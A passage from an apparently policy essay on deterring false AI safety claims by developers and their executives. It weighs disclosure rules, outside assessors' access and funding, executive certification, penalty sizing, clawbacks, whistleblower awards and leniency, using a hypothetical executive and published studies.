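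If developers must publish specified results, they can be penalized for withholding them as well as for misstating them. The duty also makes detection more likely, because anyone can notice a missing number on a standard form. California, New York and Illinois already require summaries of risk assessments, but the developer chooses what to assess, and incident reports stay confidential. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A stricter rule would also make those incidents public and name the developer, once the developer had fixed any weakness that others could exploit.

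A disclosure rule has to name the tests in advance. If developers must publish only the results they happen to have, they can avoid worrying results by not running the tests. There is some evidence from medicine that committing in advance helps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs or supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease. Of the trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their intended measures publicly, 57% reported a benefit from the treatment, compared with 8% of those published afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but researchers who have declared their measure can't swap it for a more flattering one.

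Disclosure rules achieve less when nobody enforces them. US law has long required the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% met the deadline. At the time, the regulator had not fined anyone for missing it.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more willing to uphold rules that require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought the law forced them to take positions on contested subjects. A rule that requires AI companies to report the number of safeguard failures is therefore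 on firmer legal ground than one that requires them to discuss whether a model is safe, and it leaves less room for boilerplate.

### Agreeing what to measure

A failure rate depends on who attacks the safeguard, how many times they try and what counts as a failure. Aldwick could get a rate of one in a million by counting ordinary users who never tried to build a weapon, and Dunmore could then argue that her claim was true. A standard test would specify all three. If overstatement could then raise the share price by only 0.5%, her gain would be $2.5 million and the break-even sanction would fall to $7.5 million.

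Asking companies the same questions is not enough to make their answers comparable. The OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers that includes a question about how they measure risk. One answer in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists types of measures, such as the frequency of flagged outputs, and refers readers to other documents for some of the details, so an investor could not use the answer to compare two companies.

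Scoring developers' answers puts more pressure on developers who answer vaguely. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers' disclosures item by item, gave OpenAI zero for its explanation of how it acquired training data for two of its models, although OpenAI had named broad sources, including public information and material from partners. But the only penalty for a low score is some embarrassment.

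A harder objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the most important things. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the increase below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just under two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

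Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it left readers more confident than the company was. A rule could address this, even while measurement methods are immature, by requiring companies to publish the estimate, the range and the method together. Regulators would also have to replace tests regularly, since developers can train a model to do well on a test they know.

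### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outsiders learned about the private estimate only because Anthropic had given METR access. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But by early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks who were quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

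The terms that followed differ. The table's information on Anthropic comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its information on OpenAI comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the terms of Apollo Research, another evaluator, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on thezvi.

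| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI's assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
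| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can say how this affected their conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce has six weeks, and Apollo has four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

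Anthropic's terms for METR look better, but they are the best it offers any evaluator. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish. OpenAI's pilot gives Transluce more freedom to publish than Anthropic gives SecureBio. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

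The scope of an assessment may matter more for deterrence than the number of documents the assessor can open. Suppose a team inside Aldwick would catch 60% of the lies that would otherwise stay hidden.

| What the team may examine | Chance of detection | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Every safety claim | 73% | $13.6m |
| Half of them, and Dunmore can't tell which half | 53% | $18.8m |
| Half of them, and Dunmore knows hers is not included | 33% | $30.0m |

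An executive who has negotiated the scope of an assessment knows which claims nobody will check. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments examines whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a regulator under SB 53 would most want to know.

Even generous access does not solve the problem of trade secrets. METR published a separate review, begun before the new arrangement, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid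 Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

His reason is partly sound, since publishing a method for faster AI research would increase the risk that METR was worried about. But the company also decides what counts as a secret. METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

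A government agency could receive the unredacted evidence in confidence, as bank examiners do. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to such examiners, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

Assessors also need time. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the detail cited here comes from the researchers' own report.

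### Who should pay the assessor

An assessor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, which protects its independence but would be hard to sustain across a whole industry.

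A field experiment suggests that how auditors are paid greatly affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

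The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool contributed by itself. Pollution auditors could also take readings with an instrument, whereas two competent assessors could disagree about whether a model conceals its aims. Still, lawmakers could copy the design by charging every large developer a fee and letting an agency assign the assessors. The Illinois law bans fees that depend on the result but still lets the developer hire its auditor.

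### Making one person answer for the claim

If an assessor exposes the false figure, Dunmore may say that she never saw the real one. Suppose half of all discovered lies lead to no personal sanction because nobody can prove what the executive knew. Her chance of being sanctioned is then one in six, and the break-even sanction doubles to $60 million. If she had to certify that she had reviewed the test results, and this raised the share of discovered lies that lead to a personal sanction to three quarters, the break-even sanction would fall to $40 million.

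Sarbanes-Oxley already requires chief executives of public companies to certify their companies' accounts. New York's financial regulator requires a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to sign a similar certificate for cybersecurity. An AI developer's executives could sign one for safety, with the test results attached so that they could not plausibly claim ignorance.

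Signing can become routine, though, and there is little evidence that it works. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices barely reacted when the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to certify their accounts in 2002. Investors may have already known which accounts to trust. The acquittal of HealthSouth's chief executive also shows that signing false accounts does not guarantee a conviction.

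### Setting the size of the penalty

A fine based on revenue can be very large and still fail to deter Dunmore. If Aldwick has $10 billion in revenue and is worth $50 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's maximum rate, comes to $300 million. Dunmore owns 1% of the company, so she bears $3 million of the fine, a tenth of the amount needed to deter her.

Basing an executive's personal penalty on her own gain is more precise, but the multiple of that gain has to reflect the chance of detection. If she gained $10 million and the chance of detection were one in ten, the total sanction would have to be $100 million. The SEC's usual maximum, twice the gain, would take only $20 million from her.

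Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, argue that the penalty should also rise steeply with the size of the fraud. They examined 1,173 corrections to company accounts between 2005 and 2021 that probably involved deliberate manipulation. The largest fifth made up 92% of the total amount misstated. Above a certain size, the frequency of frauds larger than x follows a power law:

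share of frauds larger than x = C × x^(−0.65)

C is a constant. The low exponent means that very large frauds are surprisingly common. Frauds more than ten times a given size are 22% as common as frauds above that size. With an exponent of one, which is typical of city populations, the figure would be 10%.

Cheynel and colleagues' explanation is that executives learn from whether they are caught. A manager does not know whether the people watching her are competent, so she starts with a small lie. When nobody notices, she becomes less confident that they are and tells a bigger one. Suppose Dunmore believes there is an even chance that Aldwick's assessor is competent, and that an incompetent assessor catches nothing. The table shows how likely she thinks her next lie is to be caught.

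| Lies told without being caught | If a competent assessor catches 40% | If a competent assessor catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| One | 15% | 13% |
| Two | 11% | 3% |
| Three | 7% | Under 1% |

The stricter assessor deters the executive more at first. But if she gets away with one lie, she quickly concludes that the assessor is incompetent, and by the third lie she fears detection less than she would under the weaker one. Cheynel and colleagues find that more intensive detection can increase fraud for this reason. An agency could make executives slower to draw this conclusion by showing that its assessors are competent, for example by planting known errors and publishing how many the assessors find.

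Their other proposal is to leave small misstatements undetected and punish large ones heavily. Dunmore then learns nothing about the assessor by getting away with a small lie, because nobody is looking for it. To learn more, she would have to tell a large lie and risk the heavy penalty.

Suppose her total sanction, in millions of dollars, is half the square of her gain. She would lose $2 million for a $2 million gain and $50 million for a $10 million gain. With a one-in-three chance of detection, any lie that brings her more than $6 million loses money on average, so reporting the false failure rate would no longer be profitable. Smaller lies still would be, and the most profitable, worth $3 million, would leave her $1.5 million ahead on average.

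That trade-off could be worthwhile for accounts. It works badly for safety, because a claim that barely moves the share price can conceal a serious danger. A regulator using this idea would have to set the threshold by possible harm, so that a slightly inflated coding score falls below it but the weapons safeguard does not. The proposal also comes from a mathematical model, and the data support the pattern of growing frauds better than they support this remedy.

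### Taking back pay when a safety claim was false

The clawback in Rule 10D-1 would take nothing from Dunmore, because a false failure rate leaves Aldwick's accounts correct. Aldwick's board could adopt its own clawback policy. If Dunmore receives $8 million a year in bonuses and shares, recovering three years of that pay would take $24 million from her. Together with the $10 million gain, this would exceed the break-even sanction even without a fine.

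The difficulty with clawing back executives' bonuses is deciding what should trigger it. Court judgments against executives are rare because most cases settle. A company's own correction comes sooner, but using it as the trigger would give executives a reason not to correct anything. A finding by an outside assessor avoids both problems, though it gives the company a stronger motive to choose a friendly assessor. Because the measurements behind these claims are immature, a sensible policy would recover the whole bonus only from an executive who knew the claim was false, and otherwise just the part that depended on the claim.

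Companies that voluntarily adopted strong clawbacks later restated their accounts less often, but their boards were probably making other improvements too. Nobody has tested a clawback for safety claims.

### Paying people to speak and letting them correct mistakes

Aldwick's engineers already know the true failure rate. If a reward for reporting it raised the chance of detection to one half, the break-even sanction would fall to $20 million. The SEC's whistleblower programme would pay an engineer between $3 million and $9 million of a $30 million recovery, but it covers false safety claims only when they deceive investors. If the same percentages applied to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the engineer would get at most $300,000, which is little compensation for risking a career and the value of unsold shares.

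Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers from retaliation but would not reward them for reporting. The need to protect trade secrets is a weaker objection to whistleblowing than to publication, because a 2016 federal law already protects people who confidentially disclose them to the government to report a suspected crime.

Fear of dismissal may be harder to overcome. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outside researchers. Whether or not the firings were justified, their colleagues may hesitate to talk to an assessor.

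Rewards also do little for an executive who wants to correct a mistake. Suppose Dunmore believed the one-in-a-million figure when she announced it and learns a month later that it was wrong. Correcting it costs her the $10 million rise in her shares. Hiding the error also costs her $10 million on average, because she has a one-in-three chance of losing $30 million. Even a small penalty for the original error would therefore make hiding it the better choice. If the chance of detection rose to one half, hiding it would cost $15 million on average, so correcting it would cost her less as long as the penalty was under $5 million.

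Leniency therefore works best where detection is already likely. It must also not let executives keep profits from shares they have already sold, or they could lie, sell and then confess. The SEC gives credit to companies that report themselves, and US pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. In cartel cases, the first company to confess can escape prosecution. Miller (2009) found that discoveries of cartels jumped after the Justice Department strengthened that offer in 1993 and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with fewer cartels forming. However, cartel members have to confess before their partners do, while a single AI developer only has to confess before its own staff report it.

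### Which measures have the best evidence

This ranking reflects the quality of the evidence for each measure, not how much the measure might achieve. None of the evidence comes from false safety claims by AI developers.

| Rank | Measure | Part of the sum it changes | Best evidence | Does it rest on financial reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside verification, with independent payment | Chance of detection | Randomised experiment with pollution auditors | Partly |
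| 2 | Whistleblower awards | Chance of detection | Employees expose more fraud in healthcare, where rewards are common | Largely |
| 3 | Duty to publish set results | Cost of silence, chance of detection | Drug trials before and after registration | No |
| 4 | Leniency for prompt correction | Cost of coming forward | Cartel discoveries after 1993 | No |
| 5 | Clawbacks | Personal sanction | Fewer restatements at companies with strong policies | Entirely |
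| 6 | Penalties scaled to the gain | Personal sanction | Economic models, and studies of how rivals react to enforcement | Almost entirely |
| 7 | Certification by an officer | Chance that discovery leads to a sanction | Little reaction from investors in 2002 | Almost entirely |
| 8 | Standard measures | Gain | Very little on their own | No |

The gap between the top two entries and the rest of the table is wider than the gaps lower down, and the order of the middle entries is debatable. Penalties rank low because researchers can rarely compare similar companies that face different maximum fines, so their low rank does not mean that fines fail.

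Standard measures of AI safety have the weakest supporting evidence of these proposals, but they may need to be introduced first. An auditor, a whistleblower or a board considering a clawback needs a claim that someone can show to be false, and there is not yet a way to test many statements about AI safety.
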